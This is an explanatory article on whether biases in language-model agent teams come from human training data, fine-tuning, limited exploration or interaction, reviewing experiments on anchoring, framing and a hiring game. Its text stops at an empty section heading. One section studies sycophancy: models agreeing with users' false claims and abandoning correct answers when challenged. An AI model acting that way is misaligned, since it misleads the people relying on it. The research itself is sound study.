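# Do Multi-Agent AI Systems Inherit Human Cognitive Biases or Develop Their Own?

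## What counts as a human-like bias, and how its origin can be tested

A multi-agent AI system consists of several programs, today mostly large language models with some software around them, that see one another's choices or messages and affect one another's behaviour. Like human committees, these systems can go along with a majority, settle on an option too early, overlook facts that only one member knows, and favour their own side. The obvious explanation is that language models learned these habits from text written by people. But any learner with little experience, or any group whose members copy one another, might fail in the same way without training on human text. The origin matters because better training data may fix a habit learned from people but will do little about one that the group's own discussion produces.

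### A bias needs a norm

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "cognitive bias" in 1972. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm, such as logic, probability or equal treatment of equals. A departure is systematic when the errors tend in the same direction rather than varying at random.

In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who cares about discrimination and social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller. This clearly violates probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable. Language models make the same error, though perhaps less often. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model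 Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the rule, against 58.5% of human ones.

Other biases need other norms. Anchoring is a shift in an answer towards a number mentioned in the question, and the norm is to ignore that number. Framing is a change of answer when only the wording changes, say from "90% survive" to "10% die", and the norm is to give the same answer to both. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) lists the normative response beside each of these biases in its scoring table. This practice is worth copying because the right norm can depend on context. For example, a sensible judge would ignore an anchor from a random number generator, because it carries no information, but would move towards one from a reliable source.

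Whether following a majority is an error also depends on the norm, and this case matters more for teams. Suppose an agent has worked out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but switches to Sydney after three other agents give that answer. That is an error by the norm of truth. If the agents instead have to agree on a name for an object, and any name will do, joining the majority is the quickest way to agree and breaks no norm. When the agent is unsure and the others may have evidence that it lacks, whether it should switch depends on how strong their agreement is as evidence. Psychologists have debated such questions for decades. Gerd Gigerenzer, for one, argues that many supposed biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in the situations where they use them.

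### How researchers score a bias

A single answer rarely reveals a bias. A manager who wants to spend 80% of a budget on social media, for example, may have good reasons. Researchers therefore ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with an added element that should make no difference, and measure how much the answer changes.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases. In one anchoring pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, allocating a budget to promote a new service. The control prompt contains the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and eleven options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt adds the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" before that one and is otherwise identical.

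Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, puts each prompt to a model ten times and computes

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average option numbers under control and treatment and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that the bias predicts for people. Say a model picks option 5 (40%) on average without the anchor and option 8 (70%) with it. Its score is (8 − 5)/10 = 0.3. For most of their tests Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of the two answers instead, which would turn the same pair into 3/8, or about 0.38. So scores from different papers do not compare directly, even where the questions are the same.

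A score of zero means that the added element made no difference, but the answer may still be poor. For example, a model that allocates 0% to everything is unaffected by anchors. A single pair of answers is weak evidence because answers vary by chance. As a check, Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picks options at random. Its scores averaged about zero on every bias, but their average size, ignoring sign, was 0.54, larger than for any of the 20 language models.

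A bias is human-like if its score is positive, meaning that it shifts a model's answers in the same direction as people's. In 2024 Malberg and colleagues found mostly positive scores, with averages of 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing. Kraishan ran 30 items from the same benchmark, five for each of six biases, on seven newer models and got +0.16 for anchoring but −0.34 for framing. The framing still affected the models' answers, which violates the norm, but it moved all seven models in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suspects that heavy tuning on human preferences has pushed the models past neutral. This is a guess, because the study measures what the models do and not why. Five items per bias is also a small sample, and the two studies sampled answers differently. Still, the idea that language models simply mirror the people who wrote their training text does not by itself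 explain the negative framing score.

### Agents and the teams they form

An agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. In a language-model agent, the model chooses the actions, and the software around it supplies memory, tools and messages from other agents. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on sample instructions with good answers, or on people's ratings of its own answers, until it behaves like an assistant. The model could pick up human habits at either stage. Some agents in later sections go through neither stage. They are simple learning algorithms that start with no knowledge and learn only from rewards.

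Agent teams take four main forms, which differ in how much one member can affect another. Independent voters answer separately, and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers. Peers in discussion read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. In a hierarchy, one agent assigns the work or makes the final decision, and the others report to it or advise it. In a large population, agents meet in pairs or small groups, none of them sees the whole population, and habits can spread from one encounter to the next. Independent voters cannot conform to one another because they don't see each other's answers, so any bias in their vote must come from the members or from the rule that combines their answers. In the other three forms, an agent can also mistake another agent's error for evidence.

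### Where a bias could come from

An inherited bias is one that a system has because it was trained on human text or human judgments. An independently developed bias arises from the system's task, limits or interactions, and would arise even without human data. These definitions allow four rival hypotheses.

A model may copy a bias from what people write. Malberg and colleagues think it likely that human biases "creep into" models through human-made data, instructions and feedback. Fine-tuning may also add a bias that the pretrained model lacked. *CogBias* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice opinion questions, a model picked the first-listed option 78% of the time, where chance would give 37%. It attributes this family of biases to training dynamics such as learning from human ratings. A bias added by fine-tuning could be inherited or developed independently. The preference for early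 options is inherited if the raters shared it, but not if the training procedure created it by accident.

A third possibility is that the task and the agent's own limits produce the bias, which can happen without any human text. For example, an agent that orders from two suppliers might get one late delivery and never use that supplier again. Its low estimate of the supplier would then never change, however reliable the supplier really is, because the agent has stopped collecting evidence.

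Finally, a bias may arise from interaction between agents. Several agents with the same slight leaning read one another's messages, treat the agreement as evidence, and end up certain. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) cites work on such echo chambers, where repeated discussion amplified biases in a way that did not occur with single agents. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between flaws that an agent inherits from its model and flaws that arise in interaction, and lists "collective cognitive bias" in the second group.

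The four causes can combine, and probably often do. A leaning from pretraining could be too weak to matter in one agent but determine the outcome once ten agents talk. All four causes can also lead to the same visible mistake. A convergent failure is one that can be observed in both humans and machines, though its causes may differ. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour is no evidence of an equivalent underlying process, because models reproduce several human biases but often with different magnitudes and statistical properties.

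### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct test is to vary the training while keeping the questions the same. Two pretrained models are each fine-tuned on the instruction data that belonged to the other, a method Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. Pretraining is the likelier source if the biases stay with the pretrained model, and fine-tuning is if they follow the instruction data. Pretraining one model several times on different texts would be a cleaner test, but they dismiss it as too expensive. Because two pretrained models can differ in architecture as well as in training text, even a clear result in favor of pretraining would leave some doubt about whether human text caused the biases.

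Experimenters can also use material for which there are no existing stereotypes or preferences to copy. A model may have absorbed stereotypes about nurses, but not about a group invented for the experiment, as in the hiring game described in a later section. Meaningless options, such as arbitrary letters, serve the same purpose in choice tasks. Even these need shuffling, because a model may favour whatever comes first. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of options in a random half of their tests for this reason. Invented labels cannot rule out that the model copied a more general habit, such as judging a whole group by its first few members.

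Another clue is whether the bias changes direction between runs. Human text leans a particular way, so a copied bias should lean that way every time. A bias that comes from early luck getting locked in should be strong in every run but favour different options. In a similar test of training, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned the model OLMo-7B three times on the same instruction data, changing only the random seed, which fixes details such as the order of the examples. The scores for framing were 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60, which looks like a stable property of the model. The scores for status quo preference were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27, which looks much more like luck. However, three runs are very few, and measurement noise alone can flip the sign of a bias close to zero. A constant direction does not prove inheritance either, since a training accident that favours the first option would also be constant.

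Agents trained without human data provide a sharper test of a bias's origin. If a simple learning algorithm develops the same bias as a language model on the same task, the bias can arise without human data. The language model might still have copied it from human data, so researchers need to check whether the model's behaviour follows the same pattern as the simple learner's.

The natural test for an effect of interaction is to compare one agent with many, but the baseline should be a vote among agents that have no contact, because counting votes amplifies a leaning by itself. If a single agent, asked repeatedly, chooses option A 60% of the time, five such agents voting independently will produce a majority for A about 68% of the time, and 25 will do so about 85% of the time. A team of five that discusses the question and picks A 68% of the time therefore provides no evidence that interaction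 added anything to the effect of voting.

### When the bias is in the prompt

Some experiments with biased agent teams can't show where biases originate, because the researchers introduce the biases themselves. Hassan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, simulated a clinic in which all the agents ran on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent, ordered tests from a measurement agent, could consult a specialist agent, and then gave a diagnosis. The researchers wrote each bias into the doctor's prompt. For recency bias, the prompt described a similar recent case that had turned out to be cancer and included the sentence "This affects how you interact with the patient."

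All 22 cognitive biases lowered accuracy on both sets of cases. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the doctor agent got 80% right with no bias in the prompt and 48% with a prompt for premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too soon). On harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the bandwagon prompt lowered accuracy from 52% to 24%. Each condition had only 25 cases, so a single diagnosis changes accuracy by four percentage points. The drop from 80% to 76% under anchoring amounts to one more wrong diagnosis, compared with eight for the drop to 48%.

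These numbers are useful for judging how much damage a biased doctor agent does and whether a specialist agent working with it can repair that damage. They are not evidence of where biases come from, because the experimenters told the model to be biased, and a model that jumps to conclusions when told to shows only that it follows instructions. The same is true of *AgentClinic* (2024), an earlier benchmark that embedded biases in both doctor and patient agents.

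In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong suggestion at the point where the doctor agent's diagnosis was shifting most, with reasoning in the style of one of nine biases. Over 50 cases, accuracy ranged from 44% (overconfidence) to 52% (representativeness), compared with 50% with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions without any bias gave 48%, so the biased reasoning seems to have added little. Though not instructed to, the doctor agent tended to finish early after correct suggestions, sometimes without consulting the specialist. This looks like premature closure that the agent developed itself, although stopping early after a correct suggestion is not obviously an error.

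A prompt can also create the conditions for a bias without containing the bias itself. *From Single to Societal* (2025) gave agents personas with demographic traits or personalities, and found that a less insistent agent was more likely to conform when it interacted with a highly trustworthy one. The researchers assigned the personas, but the extra conformity came from the agents, so its origin is still an open question that the tests above could address.

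## Biases that come from human text and fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not they were right. Suppose the training text contains thousands of negotiations in which a high opening price goes with a high final price. A model will predict these texts better if it takes the opening price into account, so training pushes it towards anchoring. If a user later mentions a large number and asks for a fair price, the model will tend to suggest a higher price than it otherwise would. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that statistical learning from human text can embed decision tendencies even without explicit rewards.

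Human text could produce the same behaviour in at least two other ways. Psychology textbooks describe the famous bias experiments and their results, so a model may recognise an experiment and give the answer that a typical participant gave. Also, a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again, so a model may learn from human text to lean towards a number simply because it is in the prompt, without copying anyone's bad judgment.

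Fine-tuning can then weaken the biases left by pretraining or add new ones. Kraishan describes one study in which the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues designed their cross-tuning experiment to find out whether pretraining or fine-tuning affects a model's biases more. They wanted two models whose scores had moved in opposite directions after fine-tuning, because otherwise swapping the instruction data might have no visible effect. The open models OLMo-7B and T5-11B met this condition on two of the three scores below.

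| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. The score for each bias is the share of treatment questions on which the model picks the option the bias predicts, minus the same share for the control questions.

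OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. The fine-tuned T5 had learned from Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model separately on each dataset, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations, to produce twelve new models. To save computing time, they trained a set of added weights instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They then scored every model on the 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, plus the certainty effect and belief bias.

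To compare whole patterns of bias, they wrote each model's 32 scores as a list, its bias vector, and treated the list as a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases are close together in this space. The question is then whether the models group by instruction data or by pretrained model. One standard measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score,

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

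where $a$ is a model's average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the other group. Averaged over all models, a score near 1 means two tight and separate groups, and a score near zero means that the groups overlap.

Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Grouping by pretrained model did significantly better than shuffled labels, but grouping by instruction data did not. When the researchers used 200 separate scenario scores for most biases instead of one average, both groupings did significantly better than shuffled labels, and grouping by pretrained model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034). An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without using their training history separated OLMo from T5 with two exceptions.

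Still, 0.104 is a low silhouette score. Pretraining explains more than the instruction data do, but the groups overlap a good deal, and some biases don't follow the overall pattern. Here are three of them, averaged over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
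| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias hardly change when the instruction data change. But loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is positive after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 and slightly negative after Flan, whichever pretrained model was used. These averages are rough. For example, the three loss-aversion scores for T5 with Tulu-2 were 0.30, 0.02 and 0.19. The averages also correlate only moderately with the scores of the original, fully fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

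As a check, Itzhak and colleagues tested versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody had selected these two datasets for opposite biases, and the developers had trained all the models' weights rather than an added set. These models also grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data.

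### Why a pretraining origin is not yet a human one

Comparing OLMo and T5 does not establish that the models learned their biases from biased people, because the two differ in more than their training text. T5 has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output, and it learned by filling gaps in passages. OLMo has a single network that predicts the next word. Either difference might affect how a model responds to an anchor or a frame. The check on Llama 2 and Mistral helps because both predict the next word and have similar architectures, though their training texts and many details of their training differ.

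The belief-bias scores raise a bigger difficulty. Both models learned mostly from text written by people, who tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. If the models had simply absorbed this tendency, both should have positive scores on valid arguments, yet OLMo's average is negative with either instruction dataset. Perhaps the two collections of text differ in some relevant way. Itzhak and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, but their candidates include how developers filter the text and split it into tokens, which have little to do with human judgment.

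If pretraining is the source, it is also odd that the pretrained models' bias scores are nearly all close to zero. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a latent bias, which shows only once the model has learned to answer questions. This is plausible, because before fine-tuning OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 23.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, so they may not have understood the bias questions at all. But in that case, their bias scores can't confirm that the bias was already there.

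Nobody seems to have run the more expensive test of pretraining one model on different texts, or to have repeated the swap on larger, current models. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did the nearest follow-up, *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They gave each model 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" 30 times each, then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A preference is deep if the same answer dominates in both tests and shallow if it dominates only in reply to the direct request. An early fine-tuned version of OLMo-3-7B had a deep preference for the monarch, which it chose every time when asked directly and in 93% of the situations.

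The pretrained OLMo-3-7B had a deep preference on 9.8% of the requests and a shallow one on 8.0%. After all stages of fine-tuning, the figures rose to 12.6% and 38.9%. When Vo and colleagues trained the early fine-tuned version further to give more varied answers, deep preferences fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. So deep preferences seem to come from pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly adds shallow ones, which depend on the wording. This agrees with the cross-tuning result, but a preference for monarch butterflies is not an error of judgment like belief bias, and the model is no larger than the OLMo that Itzhak and colleagues used.

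### Sycophancy and human approval

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user whose claim should be corrected. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. The usual explanation is that models learn sycophancy from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will give such answers higher scores. Raters' other preferences can affect the language model in the same way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces language models' overconfidence to raters' bias against answers that express uncertainty.

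Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of it, the new probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating and $\lambda$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model at first agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If agreeing answers get ratings 0.5 higher and $\lambda$ is 2, agreement rises to 40%. With $\lambda$ at 4 it rises to 65%. If the corrections get the higher ratings instead, agreement falls to 8% at $\lambda = 2$. The starting point also matters: a model that agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time after the weaker training. So optimisation can turn a slight preference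 among raters into a large change in behaviour, but only if the model was already unsure.

Human raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user, but only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with the user in three sets of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

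The gap was often largest where the user was right, which is not a fault in the raters. On false claims about moral or personal matters, however, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so it depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. These results weaken the simple claim that people reward flattery, but they don't refute Shapira and colleagues' account, because nobody trained a model on the ratings to see how much optimisation would widen the gap.

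A model can also learn to agree too much from an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that applied these rules. The trained model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The difference was small, but the rate was higher for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values picked at random gave effects in both directions.

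Models may start giving way to users even before any training on ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five open model families, from the pretrained model to the released one. They found that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours that develop differently during training.

In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before a multiple-choice question. Every pretrained model already moved towards the claimed answer, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Fine-tuning changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the one with more influence on the pretrained model also had more influence on the released model. However, the neutral sentence "One of the listed options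 is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so much of this deference looks more like a tendency to repeat words from the prompt than respect for experts.

In the other test, the model answered first, and the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned version dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it was built from, and the released models did so more than half the time on the questions where they were least certain. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers rather than ratings. Later training on preferences reduced it in the Tülu-3 family, but it grew with every stage in the OLMo-2 family. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues also ran the first test on models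 of up to 72 billion and found that claims influenced them about as much, but they don't report the conversational test at that size.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, offer a possible mechanism. They traced the effect of four kinds of misleading hint to largely the same few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between places in the text. These heads already had this role in pretrained models. Fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading hint, was enough to activate them in chat. The final stage of reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of the hints in almost every comparison.

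*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), an earlier paper by a group that included the same three researchers, reports conflicting evidence that pretrained models almost never follow such hints. The format could explain part of the conflict, because Gupta and colleagues saw most pretrained models follow hints in plain text. However, Yao and colleagues tested their models in both plain text and chat format and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour.

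Pretraining seems to make models open to suggestion, and assistant training seems to turn this into giving way in conversation. Ratings can make this worse, but they don't have to. The ratings stage also depends on pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences in values between model families persisted in the reward models despite many changes to the preference data, and across a hundredfold range of model sizes.

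Text placed just before the question can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user there, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In an agent team, another agent's message may reach the model in the same form as a user's, so the same tendency to agree could increase agreement between agents.

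### Anchoring and framing in recent models

If models copied these biases from people, recent models should at least be biased in the same direction, and for anchoring they mostly are. All seven models in Kraishan's tests moved towards the anchor. Their scores ranged from +0.11 for a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering to +0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without such reasoning. The models' biases did not reliably shrink as they produced more reasoning. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five test items, but by only 0.015 on average, which could be chance with so few items.

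As the previous section described, all seven models showed framing effects in the opposite direction from those in people. *CogBias*, however, cites two studies from 2024 that found framing effects comparable to those in people, and sometimes stronger after instruction tuning. Either newer fine-tuning has reversed the effect or the tests measure different things. Loss aversion was also reversed in the seven models, with an average of −0.59, but the items differed so much that the true value could be about zero. Kraishan suggests that models trained to give rational answers may pick the option with the highest expected value, which would look like reversed loss aversion. The models showed no clear sign of the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

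Some findings give reason to doubt the tests. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) had models judge whether code contained security flaws, and framing was the strongest and most consistent bias. The models missed more flaws when the framing was positive and caught more when the wording suggested a violation. Anchoring had the expected effect in six models, including Claude and Gemini, and the opposite effect in GPT. *FramingQA* (2026) framed questions by naming either the right answer or a wrong one, and models gave inconsistent answers to the same facts in law, medicine, finance and robotics. A loaded question differs from a choice between gains and losses, so a model could easily be biased by one and not the other.

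Even when researchers test for a single bias, their choices in setting up the experiment can lead to different conclusions. To demonstrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) built 2,430 versions of an anchoring test by combining nine models with various prompts, anchors and rules for outliers.

A related prediction from human psychology failed in newer models. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that models would grow more confident over five turns of building on their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, though with only 15 observations per model, the test could have missed a small change.

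Some of the variation in anchoring comes from what a model knows. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if wrong, and followed them when unsure, even if right. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found an extreme case in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Anchors had no effect on its estimates of known facts but almost completely determined its estimates of invented quantities. Bose points out that relying on the anchor for an invented quantity may not be a bias, because the anchor is the only information anyone has about it.

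Framing barely affected the same model unless the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the effect was larger for an invented story than for the textbook one. Memorised answers can't explain this, because there were none for the invented story. The model may have learned from psychology texts what framing experiments usually find, then applied that to a new case when told what the test was about. Naming the experiment may also have hinted at which answer to give. Either way, the model would have learned the pattern from writing about framing, not from imitating people whose choices framing had swayed.

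## Biases that come from exploring too little

An agent that learns from its own choices can develop a bias without any human text to copy. A hiring manager, for example, finds out how well people perform only if she hires them. Each time she fills a vacancy, she learns more about one kind of candidate but nothing about the others. An agent can exploit, by choosing the option that has done best so far, or explore, by trying an option whose value is uncertain in order to learn about it, at the risk of a worse immediate result. The agent in the first section that dropped a supplier after one late delivery explored too little.

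Researchers study this choice with the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees whether it pays, trying to win as much as possible over the whole game.

### How one early success can decide the game

Suppose a manager program repeatedly hires from four groups, and 90% of the people in every group would do the job well. The program doesn't know this. It starts with a uniform prior for each group, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its estimate of a group's success rate is

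$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

so all four groups start at 1/2. The program picks one at random, the hire succeeds, and the estimate for that group rises to 2/3. The other three stay at 1/2, because nothing has happened to change them. If the program always picks the highest estimate, it hires from the first group again. A second success raises the estimate to 3/4, and a failure after that lowers it only to 3/5, which is still the highest of the four.

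The program tries another group only if failures catch up with successes. With a success rate of 90%, the chance that they never do is 0.9 − 0.1, or 80%. So in four games out of five, the first group the program happens to try gets every job. After 40 hires with 36 successes, the program estimates this group's success rate at 37/42, or 88%, which is nearly right, but its estimate for the other groups is still 50%, which is much too low.

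A high success rate makes this worse. If only 10% of hires succeeded, the first one would probably fail, and the program would lower its estimate for that group to 1/3 and try another. Starting expectations matter too. A program that began by expecting a 91% success rate from every group, as if it had already seen nine successes from each, would leave a group after a single failure unless that group had first produced at least ten new successes.

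Thompson sampling is a better rule than always picking the highest estimate, and it has mathematical guarantees of good long-run performance. For each group, the program draws a random value from the range of success rates that the evidence so far makes plausible, then hires from the group with the highest draw. A group with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and another chance. In the example, each group has a 25% chance of getting the first job. If the first group's hire succeeds, its chance of getting the next job rises to 40%. If the hire fails instead, the chance falls to 10%. After ten successes in a row, the chance is 79%, so the program still tries the other groups, but less often as the successes accumulate.

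In a 2022 psychology paper, *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths simulated 50 such games of 40 rounds each. When all four groups had a 90% success rate, Thompson sampling mostly chose one group and rated it above the others. A program that picked groups at random chose them equally often and judged them more accurately. When the true rates were 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, Thompson sampling mostly chose the best group, and most of its estimates were accurate. Bai and colleagues also computed the best possible strategy for a game of this length, and its behaviour was consistent with these results. So the lopsided choices don't come from a badly designed rule.

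They then ran two online experiments with 2,404 people, who formed the same kind of mistaken impressions. In the first, set in the fictional Toma City, participants chose helpers for a small business from four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Participants earned one cent for each helpful choice. Afterwards they estimated how often members of each group would help.

The simulated learners, unlike the participants, had seen no human data, and their priors favoured no group, so this kind of bias can develop without being inherited from humans.

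### The hiring game

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a later version of the Toma City game, which Bai, Griffiths and Fiske designed for people. The prompt casts the model as a hiring consultant to the mayor. In each of 40 rounds, the model sees one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group, recommends one of them, and learns at once whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns a point. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job. The prompt omits this but includes the remark that "jobs may require different kinds of skills".

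The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. A consultant can therefore settle on one group for jobs like doctor and a different group for jobs like janitor. Wu and colleagues measure this with a stratification index:

$$\mathrm{SI}=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[H(U_J)-\mathbb{E}_g\big[H(\mathbf{p}_{g,r})\big]\Big],\qquad H(\mathbf{p})=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

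Here $\mathbf{p}_{g,r}$ gives the share of group $g$'s hires in run $r$ that went to each job class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over groups or runs. $H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the hires are spread. $H$ is 2 for $U_J$, a perfectly even spread over four classes, and 0 when all the hires fall into one class. A group that gets only janitor-type jobs contributes 2 to the average, and a group whose hires are split evenly between two classes contributes 1. Random choices still score a little above zero, because hires rarely spread perfectly by chance. For example, a group with four, three, two and one hires in the four classes contributes 0.15.

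The index measures segregation between job classes, not exclusion from jobs. A consultant that hired a Tufa for every vacancy would score zero, because the Tufas would be spread evenly across the classes.

Random assignment scored 0.25 in this game, and the 200 people in the comparison group scored 0.84. The newest or largest models of each family averaged 1.39 over 30 games per model and type of prompt. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it had to answer directly. Qwen 2.5-72B, prompted to reason first, came closest to people at 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval (0.72 to 1.05) that includes the human average. On a second index, which compares the groups' job distributions with one another, random assignment scored 0.29, people scored 0.56 and the models scored 0.69.

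The effect does not depend on the hiring story or the points. The average index was 1.13 when the models assigned refugees to Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps. Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents that made each hire by calling a tool. The agents scored 1.11 and 1.42, respectively.

Early luck alone may not explain the highest scores. A consultant that picked a random group for each job class at the start and never switched would sometimes pick the same group for two classes, which lowers the index. Its average over many games would be between 1.3 and 1.5, depending on how the groups are weighted. Scores of 1.79 and 1.83 are well above that, so Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 seem to have given different groups different kinds of work more often than independent lucky starts would. *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, a July 2026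 news article in Tech Brew, describes one way this could happen. After one member of a group failed as a doctor, a model stopped hiring that group for such jobs and gave its members janitor jobs instead. This goes beyond repeating what worked, because the model is inferring what a whole group is suited to. It may have learned from human text to expect groups to have their own strengths, or it may have taken the remark about skills as a hint.

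### Whether the same groups win every time

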